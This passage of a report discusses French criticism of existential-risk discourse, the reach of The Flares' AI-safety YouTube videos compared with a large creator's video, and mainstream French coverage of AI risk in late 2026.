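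Other French critics object to the subject itself. In *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, Benoit (2026) argues that "existential risk" is a deliberately vague idea that attracts investors, lets the AI giants write the rules, and distracts people from the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, a column about the press, Prévost (2026) describes a week of stories about extinction as a media panic that delighted the AI industry.

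The part about profit is a weak charge against Selle. His grant from the Future of Life Institute was small, and he sends viewers to a group that wants to stop the industry's most valuable work. A claim can also be convenient for a company and still be true. The worry about distraction is fairer, because one person can make only so many videos. JulienG also raises it, saying that the Omni video ignores the surveillance that AI already makes possible, as American and Chinese companies learn in real time what countless organisations are working on. He thinks this deserves its own video.

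The channel's reach is modest for Selle's aim. According to Manifund's *scaling ai safety awareness via content creators*, a French team spent about 20 hours checking facts and refining arguments for a video by the YouTuber Ego, which drew over 4 million views in its first months. That is nearly 40 times the views of Selle's METR video in spring 2026, and half the views The Flares had accumulated in eight years. Helping a famous creator for a few days may reach more people than a year of work on a smaller channel, although a regular audience has more chances to absorb a difficult argument and act on it.

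Concern about AI was becoming mainstream in France by the end of 2026, whether or not The Flares contributed much to it. On 4 December, the French Senate's television channel asked whether AI could escape its creators. Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University, warned of major risks if there are no safeguards (Jourdin, 2026, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*).
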